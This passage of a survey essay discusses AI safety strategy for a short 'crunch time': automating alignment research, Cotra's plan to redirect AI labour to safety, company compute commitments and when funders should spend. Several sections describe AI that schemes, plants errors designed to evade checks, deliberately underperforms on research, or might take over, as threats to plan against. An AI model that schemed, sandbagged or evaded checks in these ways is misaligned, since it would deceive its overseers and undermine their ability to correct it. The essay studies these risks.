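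By this rule, researchers would postpone most work on laws for living alongside superintelligent agents, on dividing up the galaxies, and on aligning systems far beyond the first dangerous ones. They would keep working on early concentrations of power and on which constitutional checks will stop working once AI does much of the work of government. They would also keep developing better concepts, because AI may become good at research within existing concepts before it is any good at inventing new ones. The rule is mostly compatible with MacAskill and Moorhouse's wish to act on space now, because diplomats may have to decide what goes into a treaty within a couple of years, whereas nobody will be allocating galaxies that soon.

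Strategy work is almost entirely thinking, so it is unusually well suited to being left for AI systems to do later. One reader pointed out that disease monitoring and coalition building involve delays that no amount of thinking can remove, which was Byrnes's point about wall-clock time.

In a comment beneath the essay, Ord accepted that likely AI help should influence what people work on, but denied that it should act as a filter. Let p be the probability that AI will do m times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer. If AI help makes present work m times less valuable, its expected value is multiplied by

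(1 − p) + p/m.

With m at 100, present work keeps about half of its value if p is 50% and about a tenth if p is 90%. Losing half is often not enough to justify changing subject, since one project can easily be more than twice as good as another. Ord also considered how a whole field should divide its effort. If returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt had assumed in 2015, a question with a 50% chance of timely AI help should get half as much work as an equally important one with no chance of it. A question with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much, which is still more than the token effort Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had in mind.

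Cotton-Barratt agreed with the mathematics but doubted that a discount was the right way to use it. He argued that work done now on a late question matters mainly in worlds where AI help does not come, so a planner should imagine those worlds and ask what would be useful there. He thought those worlds probably look worse than the others, but was unsure whether people today have more or less influence over them.

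Suppose ten researchers are studying how countries should share resources in space, and there is an 80% chance that AI will do this work in time. A planner using the discount cuts the team to about two, who carry on as before. A planner using Cotton-Barratt's method first asks why the help might not arrive. Perhaps AI has become very good at building rockets but is still poor at law, and diplomats have only weeks to act. The researchers should then write a short agreement that diplomats could adopt without expert advice. The project deserves all ten people if work achieves five times as much in such a world as elsewhere, but hardly anyone if it achieves only a fifth as much.

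Ord conceded that the second method is technically correct and easy enough to follow once a project has begun, but he found it harder to use when choosing between projects. They still disagreed about p. Ord thought it hard to be more than 90% confident of timely help on a given issue, because outsiders may have no access to the best systems, people may need the answer early to win others over, and AI may become good at engineering well before it is good at philosophy. Cotton-Barratt thought higher confidence reasonable for some questions. He suggested that people before the Industrial Revolution could safely have predicted that the capacity for thinking about space strategy would increase greatly before anyone reached the moon. His example is persuasive for questions that stay distant, but less so for decisions that the same AI progress brings closer. Both agreed that making timely help more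 likely could be very valuable.

### Conditions for automating alignment research

Alignment research is the work people most want to leave to AI and have most reason to check. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made automating it a goal in its own right. He borrows the term "alignment MVP", from "minimum viable product", for AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building this is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and may be much easier. People who could never build an aligned superintelligence on their own might be able to build an alignment MVP and then have it help them with the rest. They could keep supervising it, so building one does not mean handing over control.

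Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of success if people can evaluate the research, deal with scheming (in which an AI pretends to cooperate while seeking power), and supply enough resources, including time.

His analysis of evaluation starts from how people judge work in different fields. In some, including much of capabilities research, they can check whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, researchers have to interpret results, but they can keep correcting themselves using experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and speculation about the future, they can only think and argue, and they often continue to disagree.

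Alignment research includes all three. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating normal science, such as training a model to write insecure code and finding that it has become misaligned in other ways. He worries more about conceptual work, such as identifying new ways for AI to go wrong or assembling a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough to use.

Carlsmith would therefore automate the empirical part first and use it to find out how to check the rest. AI systems could run large numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In one of his examples, developers keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and physicists from other specialities try to reproduce them with the model's help. In another, experimenters plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether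 AI assistance helps people find them. People can also look at the process behind a piece of research. If a model trained on easy problems works honestly on somewhat harder ones that people can still check, that is some evidence that it will also work honestly on problems they can't check.

One reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, no matter how much effort goes into closing the gap. Developers can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue, or by the output of chips and electricity, and can try again after a failure, but alignment depends on fallible human judgement, and one failure may be final.

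In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the plan could fail badly even if no AI is scheming. Many alignment tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed, so the research will contain errors that nobody detects. People might also combine sound results into an overconfident conclusion. Suppose ten tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. All ten will miss it once in ten billion cases if they fail independently, but the rate could be close to one in ten if they share a blind spot. This is a serious difficulty for Carlsmith's order of work. He grants that a safety case is partly conceptual even when most of the research behind it is empirical, so people would have to rely on the kind of judgement he trusts least when deciding whether to trust the first automated researchers.

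Scheming makes all of this harder, because a schemer may plant errors designed to evade checks or deliberately do worse research than it could. Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems able to do this research may not be schemers, particularly if they arrive soon and resemble the models of 2025, which he thought quite unlikely to be scheming. If later systems are schemers, developers might be able to detect and prevent the scheming. As a last resort, they might extract useful work from schemers while blocking their other options. Carlsmith finds this frightening and would do it only long enough to get rid of the scheming. It would work best for empirical research, where people can check the results without trusting the researcher.

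Carlsmith has no clever answer on resources. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work to train on. Somebody has to do the tedious work of fitting AI to its tasks, and companies have to assign enough computing power and AI labour to safety, which became the centre of Cotra's plan later in the year. Even successful automation could come too late in an intelligence explosion to finish the job, so he still wants people to restrain capabilities. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made the quite optimistic guess that there might be a year with AI that makes research three times as fast and another with AI that makes it ten times as fast. If half of the benefit were lost to delays and the difficulty of speeding up safety work, that would add about six years' worth of progress.

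### Adding to human work or multiplying it

What human researchers should do in the meantime depends on how their work will combine with that of AI. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a short post from 2025, contrasts two possibilities. If H is what people contribute and A is what AI contributes, total progress is either

R = H + A or R = H × A.

In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it does not matter whether people or AI systems do it. In the multiplicative model, people become supervisors, and progress is limited by how well they can direct AI systems and judge the results. If the human contribution (H) is 10 and the AI contribution (A) is 1,000, raising H to 11 increases progress by about 0.1% in the additive model and 10% in the multiplicative one, so early human research is very valuable only if the multiplicative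 model is right.

One commenter found language models useful only for questions whose answers the commenter almost knew already, because otherwise it was too hard to tell a good answer from the convincing wrong ones that usually came first. The commenter suspected that a model could also multiply incompetence. David Demitri Africa made a related argument about funding in 2026. Africa argued that as AI makes research cheap to carry out, senior researchers with good judgement about what to work on become more valuable, so funders should support them and stop paying for extra staff. Africa thought AI was unlikely to replace this judgement within 18 months, which suggests that the multiplicative model may hold for only a limited time.

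A model between the two is R = Hᵃ × A, where a measures how much human understanding still matters. Raising H by 10% increases progress by 10% if a is 1, by about 5% if a is 0.5, and not at all if a is 0. As AI systems become better at supervising one another, a should fall, so a researcher who spends five years becoming an expert supervisor may find that the job no longer exists.

One respondent to the post took this view and did not expect a shortage of expert supervisors to hold research back for long. The respondent thought a more lasting obstacle would be that companies could not safely use their strongest models, so work on oversight would help every research programme at once. The post's author objected that nobody can measure whether a better oversight method allows the use of a stronger model at the same risk, since risk estimates are little more than guesses. The respondent suggested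 a rougher test, whether the safety team is equally worried by both plans. This test is usable, but it depends on the sort of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues distrust.

The same reply listed three kinds of work to do before crunch time: problems that people must solve before they can safely use AI for research; problems that AI will do little to speed up, such as policy and very conceptual questions; and problems that a few years of effort might turn into ones AI can speed up. The list doesn't include large engineering projects, but advice quoted beneath Nardo's post covers how to schedule them. A researcher facing seven months of work on one big project could plan it in detail, spend six months on ten smaller projects, and then carry out the plan in two months with the help of better AI.

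## October 2025 to spring 2026: Ajeya Cotra's plan for a twelve-month window

Carlsmith asked whether people could trust AI systems to do alignment research. Cotra also takes that problem seriously, but thinks companies are more likely to fail because they will have plenty of AI labour and put hardly any of it into safety. She explained this worry, and her plan for a short crunch time, in an interview with 80,000 Hours that Wiblin recorded on 20 October 2025 and the charity released in February 2026.

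The plan starts when society learns, ideally from figures that companies publish, that AI has automated all or nearly all of the research at the leading company. Progress that people had expected over the next ten to thirty years may then arrive in a year or two, or even in six months. Cotra thinks that, by default, only about twelve months might remain before there is a superintelligence that could easily take over the world. She wants people to use that time to move as much AI labour as possible from capabilities research to work that protects society from later systems.

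The first systems would help people control and align the next generation, which would help with the one after that, and so on. Cotra finds some version of this idea in the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although some of the companies are clearer than others about expecting a particular crunch time.

Cotra admits that expecting the source of a problem to solve it sounds crazy, but she thinks people have often done something similar. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, and the police got cars too. Computers gave criminals something to hack, and defenders now use them to look for weaknesses automatically. These precedents are only mildly reassuring because, as she points out, cars did not speed up every other technology or leave society perhaps a year to respond. An AI used for defense, unlike a police car, might also have a motive to help the threat it is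 meant to stop.

### What the AI systems would work on

Alignment comes first because everything else depends on it. The AI systems doing the protective work have to be honest and open to correction, and so do the systems they help build.

Cyberdefence is probably the most straightforward of the other uses. Cotra expects very capable AI to expose many weaknesses in critical systems such as power grids and weapons. Defenders could use the same AI to find and repair these weaknesses, if they use it before attackers do. In biodefence, she wants AI to speed up the detection of new pathogens, the development of treatments, and the manufacture of protective equipment and clean rooms. If robots are good enough by then, production could grow faster than a human workforce would allow.

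Her remaining uses for AI are more speculative. AI might help people reason better together, find policies that large numbers of them like, or work out an agreement between the United States and China. Wiblin read her a list of further problems, including AI-assisted power grabs and the division of resources in space, and she would for now treat many of them as problems of reasoning and negotiation. For example, nobody wants the destruction that a race to get to space first could bring, and AI could search the many possible bargains for one that the existing powers would accept.

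Wiblin suggested that an AI of doubtful loyalty would be safer to use for any of the other jobs than for alignment. Cotra disagreed, arguing that an AI that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have a reason to do bad biodefence research. An AI hiding its aims would also not want people to become better at reasoning, because they might discover those aims. She is right about the motives, but people can check some kinds of work more easily than others. A programmer can test whether a fix to power grid software works, though not whether the AI reported every weakness it found.

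If people check everything AI systems do, they become the bottleneck and lose much of the benefit of AI labour, but if they stop checking, they may give the systems the chance to take over. Cotra considers it crucial to find a combination of safeguards that lets people rely on the work without checking all of it or abandoning checks altogether.

Some protective work, such as building the stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment that Cotra wants, should not wait for AI. The stockpiles would be useful whichever abilities AI develops first, but they are slow to build, and AI may be of little help with them when the danger arrives. Wiblin imagined asking AI for a defence against a new bioweapon and receiving an excellent design and instructions to make ten billion copies, but no help making them. Cotra thinks such a gap between design and production is likely because of how developers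 train AI. They can teach a model to write convincing proposals by having people rate each one, but teaching it to run a team of thousands through a year-long project is much harder because the result comes so late.

Cotra thinks political ideas also take years to become familiar enough that people would think of them in an emergency. One example is a treaty to slow AI and direct the computing power to shared problems. AI could then draft the details, but American and Chinese officials would probably still have to meet before they felt able to ratify anything. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Cotra wants governments to make it easier for officials to use AI.

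### What has to be true for the plan to work

Cotra assumes that there will be a period when AI is capable enough to transform safety research but is not yet uncontrollable. For her plan to work, people have to notice this period as it approaches, and it has to last at least six months or a year even if nobody slows AI down.

Cotra's plan also requires AI that is good at something besides AI research. She described an unlucky case in which the available systems are brilliant only at helping later models learn from fewer examples. Wiblin objected that such a narrow system could not take over or invent weapons, so it would not be very troubling on its own. Cotra replied that it might still stumble on a training method that quickly produced something far more general. She compared it to AlphaFold, an AI that is very good at predicting how proteins fold but has no broader awareness. People would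 know they were in crunch time, and could see the time left fall from six months to three, but would have no AI that could help.

Harmful abilities might also arrive before protective ones. Wiblin gave the example of a model that is very good at designing viruses being built before any model understands medicine and society well enough to work out countermeasures. Cotra agreed this could happen. She treats AI's help with defence as a forecast that may be wrong, and wants some people to specialise now in whatever AI is likely to be worst at during crunch time.

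Cotra could already see a mild form of the problem in 2025. AI helped her friends in machine learning all day but was much less useful for her own work, which consisted of unusual lines of thought, emails and grant decisions. She expects AI to be weaker the further a task is from programming and machine learning, so it might lag in moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design. But a good deal of safety research closely resembles machine learning, including much of the alignment and control work she would want done first.

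Cotra proposes using AI to fill these gaps. By definition, AI in crunch time is very good at AI research, so people can direct that research towards the missing skills. For example, they could give a model extra training in biodefence or build software around it to improve its moral philosophy. With so much AI labour available, this would be worth far more effort than it is today.

Cotra says this would work in most cases. Her claim is most plausible where a trainer can quickly recognise success, as in software repair, which gives a clear result within seconds. A vaccine takes months to test, and there is no agreed way to score moral philosophy, so even an excellent AI engineer might not know what to train a model towards. Filling a gap would also use up part of the year. If it took four months to produce a model that was good at biodefence, only eight would be left to use it. The answer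 also does not cover Cotra's own unlucky case, where the only available systems can do nothing except make learning more efficient.

### Why companies might redirect very little

Cotra thinks the plan is more likely to fail because companies don't redirect much than because alignment turns out to be extremely hard, which Wiblin had expected her to name as the most likely cause. She accepts that AI systems might deliberately help only with capabilities, and that people who then slowed AI down would have to solve their problems without its help. But she is fairly confident that control techniques can get useful work out of early systems that are not yet vastly superhuman.

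Cotra gives the example of a company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people, of whom perhaps 100, or 0.1%, work on safety. That could still be more safety labour than the company had before, which makes the failure easy to miss. Suppose the company previously had 1,000 human researchers, including 100 on safety. Adding the AI workers doubles its safety workforce to 200, but multiplies its capabilities workforce by 112, from 900 to 100,800. To match Cotton-Barratt's illustrative ratio of one unit of safety work for every four of capabilities work, the company would need about 20,000 of the AI workers on safety.

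Competition is the main reason to expect such a small share. Cotra guesses that the leading companies will be within about a month of one another when crunch time begins. If the leader then halved its capabilities research while a rival continued at full speed, it would lose a one-month lead in two months, assuming progress is proportional to effort. Safety also competes for labour with the goods and services customers want, and some leaders might prefer to use the labour to gain power for themselves. Large companies also find it hard to change direction suddenly, and one without a ready plan could spend much of a short crunch time arguing about what to do.

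Wiblin proposed a contract under which every company would devote, say, half of its computing power to safety, so that none lost its position. Cotra expected big antitrust problems. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, Felstead (2026) also warned, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent it. Kitson (2026) reports, in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, that by mid-September OpenAI had nonetheless been working with its two main rivals on safety for several weeks. But joint safety work requires a company to give up far less than a joint limit on capabilities research would.

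A government could impose the share by law, without a contract. Cotra doubts this would be easy because someone would have to decide what counts as safety research. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more profitable. Auditors would have to ask each team what it was working on and understand the answer, and she thinks almost no regulators have enough technical knowledge to do that.

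Dean and Larsen (2026) offer a partial solution in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They propose that companies measure capabilities work instead, including any project that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Each company would log the hours its chips spent on each job, convert different chips to a common unit, and use AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as having no effect on capabilities. An outside auditor would then check the figures.

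The pair concede that many cases would be hard to classify and that companies would face heavy pressure to cheat. They do not think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they believe further measures could limit the error to about 6%. In their example of a company under no restrictions, research that does not advance capabilities takes 4% of computing power. If the 6% refers to all of a company's computing power, auditors could catch a company that promised to cut capabilities work from 66% to 20% and did not, but they might miss a broken promise to double safety research from 4% to 8%.

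Cotra proposes that companies gradually raise the share of their resources that goes to safety as AI improves, so that they don't need to make an enormous jump at the end. She would like them to report how much human labour, AI labour and model training goes to safety and how much to capabilities, if they can be induced to do so honestly.

A company that starts early can give safety new resources instead of taking them from other teams. Suppose its research computing power doubles while safety's share rises from 6% to 50%. Capabilities research then grows from 94% to 100% of the original total, so no team has to give up chips. But a rival with the same growth that kept safety's share at 6% would double its capabilities research, so gradual increases make the change easier inside a company without removing the pressure from competitors.

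### What companies have committed to

By spring 2026 there were signs that the step-by-step approach had less time than Cotra had assumed. In the interview, she expected AI that outperforms the best human experts at any computer-based task to arrive in the early 2030s. On 5 March, about two weeks after the interview's release, she published a post saying that she had underestimated AI capabilities again. *It's Crunch Time*, a reissue of the interview by the podcast Cognitive Revolution, reports that events were already starting to meet forecasts she had made in January. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, concluded that crunch time was arguably already here. He had signed a petition to ban superintelligence the previous October because he thought people did not understand AI well enough to bet on Cotra's kind of plan.

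When he released the episode, Wiblin wrote that no company had made a quantitative commitment to redirect AI labour during crunch time. OpenAI had made a related promise in 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team, which was to work out how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge and that its managers turned down the team's requests for computing power. The team published some research, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Keeping the promise should have been easier then than it would be in crunch time, because no intelligence explosion was under way.

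The most informative company document since the interview is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, which gives figures on the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. Anthropic mentioned reserving some computing power for safety as an example of what developers could do. It did not promise to maintain or raise its own share, though it said its figures would probably change if companies coordinated on slowing down.

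This 6% is sixty times the share in Cotra's illustration, but hers is a share of AI labour, while Anthropic's is a share of the computing power for all research, including experiments that people run. AI-driven research took about 12% of that computing power in the same week. Based on the 6% and 12% figures alone, safety could have received anything from none of the AI labour to half of it. The 6% may also understate Anthropic's safety effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes the company's caution that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model.

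Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that Anthropic chose to report computing power partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other research inputs. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and have them monitor the figures. If a company regularly publishes its share, others can more easily notice if the share falls in crunch time, even if the company has made no promise.

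In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to the computing power it needed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). People could mistake this for a renewal of its old pledge, but the added computing power is for monitoring its AI systems, and none of it necessarily goes to research on making later systems safe. OpenAI also paused some frontier training at the time, which was a real sacrifice, while Anthropic saw no need to pause.

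The wider trend in voluntary promises was discouraging. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a report in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk. Across the industry, companies scored lowest on existential safety, one of six categories, although they received credit for provisions on losing control of AI.

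On 19 November 2026, ptd was still calling for the kind of commitment Cotra wanted, which suggests that none was widely known. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies promise to devote 25% of their computing power to safety by the time AI reaches 205 on a capabilities index, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model in ptd's comparison, scored 169. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of a plant's capital cost.

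ptd admits that this is far too little but thinks companies might accept it, and that it would set a useful precedent. The timing is a bigger weakness. One forecast puts AI that outperforms the top experts at 210 on the same index. By ptd's rough conversion, five points correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks that AI can complete, so the 25% would become due only one doubling before that. To avoid a large jump at the end, as Cotra recommends, companies would also need lower targets at 175 or 185.

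One argument against an early commitment is that nobody yet knows which safety research will be worth funding. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines this in a model of a company that divides its computing power between capabilities, safety and customers. Among the fixed shares Gan tests, the company loses little by committing before the best safety methods are known, unless safety work also advances capabilities.

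Gan also finds that the extra computing power does not have to come from capabilities research. If the company takes it from customers and spends most of it early, a 75% chance of catastrophe falls to 51% in the baseline case, and a 25% chance falls to 14%. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research does at most one percentage point better. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they matter for Cotra's worry about rivals. Serving fewer customers reduces a company's revenue, but cutting capabilities research also sets it back technically. A company with patient investors may find the revenue easier to give up.

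### A pause as a matter of degree

Wiblin asked why people should not just stop when the alarm goes off. Cotra hopes they will pause just before an intelligence explosion, because she does not think twelve months is enough. She sees her plan as a way to make the pause less absolute and to decide what to do with it. The share of AI labour that goes into making AI better and more plentiful is almost 100% if companies carry on as usual and 0% in a complete stop, and people can choose any point in between.

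If the pace of progress is proportional to the share of AI labour, s, that goes into capabilities, a transition that would take 12 months at full speed takes 12/s months. This holds even if each advance speeds up the next, because every stage takes 1/s times as long. The protective work done during the transition equals 12(1 − s)/s months of work by the entire AI workforce.

| Share of AI labour on capabilities | Length of the transition | Protective work, as time of the whole AI workforce |
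|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 12 months | About 9 hours |
| 90% | 13 months | 1.3 months |
| 50% | 2 years | 1 year |
| 10% | 10 years | 9 years |
| 0% | No end while the pause lasts | As long as the pause lasts |

The first row is Cotra's example of failure. If 100 out of 100,000 workers do safety research for a year, they achieve as much as the whole workforce could in a working day. Reducing the share of work spent on capabilities from 99.9% to 90% lengthens the transition by little more than a month but increases the protective work about a hundredfold.

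The calculation is too optimistic if the last workers on a project contribute less than the first. If progress depends on the square root of labour, cutting capabilities work to 10% makes the transition only about three times as long, and making it ten times as long would require cutting that work to 1%. Every company also has to make the cut, because if only one does, its rivals will keep advancing the frontier. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company under restrictions reduces capabilities work from 66% of its computing power to 20%, which would turn twelve months into about forty if progress were proportional to computing power.

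If there were a clear warning, Cotra would vote to make the transition at least ten times as long, so it took ten or twenty years instead of one. She would prefer slow, continuous progress to a ten-year halt followed by a restart, because AI might jump ahead when the halt ended. Steady progress would also let people study each slightly stronger system before the next one arrived.

Cotra would sometimes deliberately push capabilities a little further if the result was AI that was much better at biodefence and still easy to control. This makes sense for a developer that can tell which steps are safe. But a company under pressure from rivals could give the same justification for every new model, and the case for each step would depend largely on the company's own judgement of the risk.

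Cotra's preferred pace is less extreme than it sounds. She finds that many people who want to speed up AI expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and want to cut that to 35. People worried about extinction often expect the whole transition to take between a week and five years, and want to stretch it to ten. As Wiblin observed, the two groups may want fairly similar speeds but push in opposite directions because they disagree about what will happen if nobody intervenes.

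## 2022–2026: Holding money and computing power in reserve

A charitable foundation has no AI workforce to redirect in crunch time, but it may be able to hire one. Invested money grows in the meantime, and by then AI should do far more with each dollar. But saved money does no good until someone spends it, and it is wasted if crunch time ends first.

### A model of when to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on safety research and how much on influence over AI development, and invests the rest. Research and influence together make up "preparedness". The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra work achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again.

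Since the funder does not know when AGI will arrive, the model looks for the spending plan that maximises

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving t years from now and Q(t) is the chance of success given the preparation done by then. The last factor takes off 2% a year for other disasters that would make the work useless.

Several of the model's inputs count against saving. Cook guessed that doubling a year's spending would increase that year's growth in research by only 23% and in influence by only 15%, so spending a decade's budget in one year would be wasteful. Influence also fades, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, and competition eventually makes it fifty times as expensive as it was in 2015. The main reason to save is the return on money, which starts at 20% a year and declines towards 8.5%. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs,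 and Cook spent only five minutes thinking about some of them.

The best plans involved spending between 5% and 35% of the fund each year, while actual spending was at most 3%. If success was moderately difficult, the best average yearly rate up to 2030 was about 30% for a median AGI date of 2030, 12% for 2040 and 10% for 2050. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* used a simpler model, in which the best rate was never above 5% a year, even when AGI was likely to come soon. That model also counted money left over after AGI as a benefit, which favours saving.

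Cook and Corlouer's timelines are now outdated. In October 2022, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus was 2040, and they treated arrival around 2030 as their early case. Someone who still expects AGI in 2030 can't simply adopt the 30%, because it was an average over eight years and only four are left. Their funding figures became outdated sooner. Of the $32.3 billion they counted in the effective altruism movement, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

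The model can also include a "fire alarm", which tells the funder exactly when AGI will arrive. If the funder could spend 10% of its money in the six months after the alarm, the plan scored 36% better than with no alarm. If it could spend 20% over a year, the plan scored 56% better. Unexpectedly, the best plan with an alarm also spent more beforehand. The S-shaped curve may be the reason, since a late burst of spending can lift a funder onto the steep part of the curve only if it is already well prepared. These gains depend on the alarm being perfectly accurate, and no such alarm exists.

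Another result in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* is that spending peaks after the single most likely year for AGI. This surprised one reader, who asked whether it counted against the whole model. A later peak can make sense when the fund is growing faster than the yearly chance of AGI is falling, but a funder who followed the plan would more often than not be holding a large unspent sum in the year it thought most dangerous.

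### Buying AI labour in a hurry

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin suggested that Cotra's employer, then called Open Philanthropy and now Coefficient Giving, might do best to hold billions of dollars until crunch time and then spend them extremely quickly on computing power. Cotra agreed this was possible. More than 80% of the foundation's grant money paid people's salaries, and within a few years AI might be better than most of those people at their work. The foundation would then mostly pay for access to models or rent chips to run them.

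She did not want the foundation to wait passively. It could repeatedly test whether AI could do its grantees' work. It could also record what it spent on AI for grantees separately from other grants, to see whether AI's share of spending was rising as fast as AI was improving. If AI became good at mathematics first, the foundation could immediately shift its technical grants towards mathematical research.

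The hardest problem is that the best models may not be for sale. A company far ahead of its rivals could keep its strongest system for itself and sell one only slightly better than theirs. Cotra bets that this will not happen early in crunch time, when she expects the leaders to be close together and investors to be pressing for revenue. The gaps may widen later, because when growth is accelerating, the company that reaches a milestone first pulls further ahead. If she is right, a fund will have the best access to models at the start of crunch time, when the evidence that it has started is weakest.

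Even a willing seller might charge too much, since every chip rented to a charity is one the company can't use to train its next model. A fund can protect itself by owning chips, renting them to businesses in ordinary times and taking them back in crunch time. It would still have to persuade a developer to let it run the latest model on them. *Just Compute* suggested a charity that would buy advanced chips for academic researchers, but its proposer conceded in discussion that running a data centre was probably far too much overhead.

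Shares are simpler, and Cotra mentioned Nvidia and other listed companies that should gain if computing power becomes expensive. But share prices also reflect profits and expectations, not just the price of computing time. Shares in a particular AI company are riskier because a slump in AI or a new competitor could ruin it before crunch time arrives.

The foundation might also be too slow. Cotra described a process in which a junior employee finds an opportunity and persuades a manager, who persuades someone more senior, through two to four layers. Nobody would let the junior employee decide on a billion dollars, and there was no other procedure for a decision of that size. Wiblin thought that in the donors' place he would dither, for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm.

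Uneven progress in AI could make the hesitation worse. If AI had already taken over much of the foundation's own work, its staff would know from experience how useful it was, and might have the equivalent of 1,000 people on the AI team instead of 45. But AI might be excellent at mathematics and safety research and still make terrible mistakes when judging grants. The foundation would then have to spend enormous sums on a workforce it barely used itself.

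People can move faster in a recognised emergency. After FTX collapsed, hundreds of people lost grants they had been promised or feared losing them, and Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made about 50 in six weeks. She could not look closely at any of them. Such limited scrutiny may be acceptable for rescuing existing projects, but it is a poor way to choose a new billion-dollar project.

### An illustrative reserve

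An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. A fund can spend 100 now or invest it for three years at 10% a year, which turns it into 133. By then computing power costs five times as much, but each unit does ten times as much useful work, so a dollar buys twice as much work as it does today. The 133 therefore buys as much work as 266 would today. If the fund has only a 50% chance of getting access to the best models, the expected amount falls to 133. If it also has only a 60% chance of acting in time, the expected amount falls to 80, and spending the 100 now is better.

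The margin is narrow. Changing any one of the five assumptions to its value in the last column makes the two choices equal.

| Assumption | In the example | Where waiting breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly return on investment | 10% | About 19% |
| Rise in the price of computing power | 5 times | About 4 times |
| Useful work per unit of computing power | 10 times | About 12.5 times |
| Chance of access to the best models | 50% | About 63% |
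| Chance of acting in time | 60% | About 75% |

The fund has the most control over the last of these. Its trustees could agree in advance who can release the money and on what evidence. If this raised the chance of acting in time to 80%, waiting would be worth 106.

A hedge changes the answer even more easily. Suppose the fund puts a tenth of its money into assets that rise fivefold along with the price of computing power. After three years it has 170 instead of 133, and waiting is worth about 102. With half the money in such assets, waiting is worth 190. Real assets would follow the price less exactly, but even an imperfect hedge is valuable when the fund plans to buy computing power and the price may rise.

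The example also treats the money as worthless if the fund misses its chance. If a dollar left over could still do a little more than a fifth as much good as a dollar spent today, waiting would be the better choice. A foundation that also supports global health could easily meet that condition, but one that expects a missed chance to mean extinction could not.

### Which arrival date to save for

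The example so far assumes that crunch time is three years away. A funder who is unsure of the date must decide how much weight to give each possible date. Forethought's January 2026 note on timelines and leverage compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, without considering how likely each is.

The note calculates the value of preventing an AI takeover by multiplying the reduction in risk by the value of the future that would follow. Two of its contributors, Mia and Will, guessed that a future without a takeover is worth about 1.3 or 1.5 times as much if automation comes in 2035 as if it comes in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

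Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start today may well manage this. They have close ties with the companies now in front, but could lose those ties if governments or Chinese developers took the lead. Other institutions will also spend more on the problem later, so each person will be able to add less. Funders, however, would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027, because there are too few trained people to hire. By 2035 there would be more organisations to fund, and a slower takeoff might give funders longer to hire AI researchers. The movement's resources have grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply them by two to six. The note therefore advises funders to concentrate on dates nearer to 2035.

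It tentatively favours dates as late as 2045 for work on improving a future in which people have kept control, because a takeover is less likely then, so the work is less likely to be wasted. All of this rests on rough guesses, so the distinction between probability and leverage is more useful than the figures. The contributors thought that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the earliest date look best.

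In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He argued that because experts disagree so much, people should plan for the whole range instead of a single year. He calculated that Kokotajlo's forecast, which people often describe as short, implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later.

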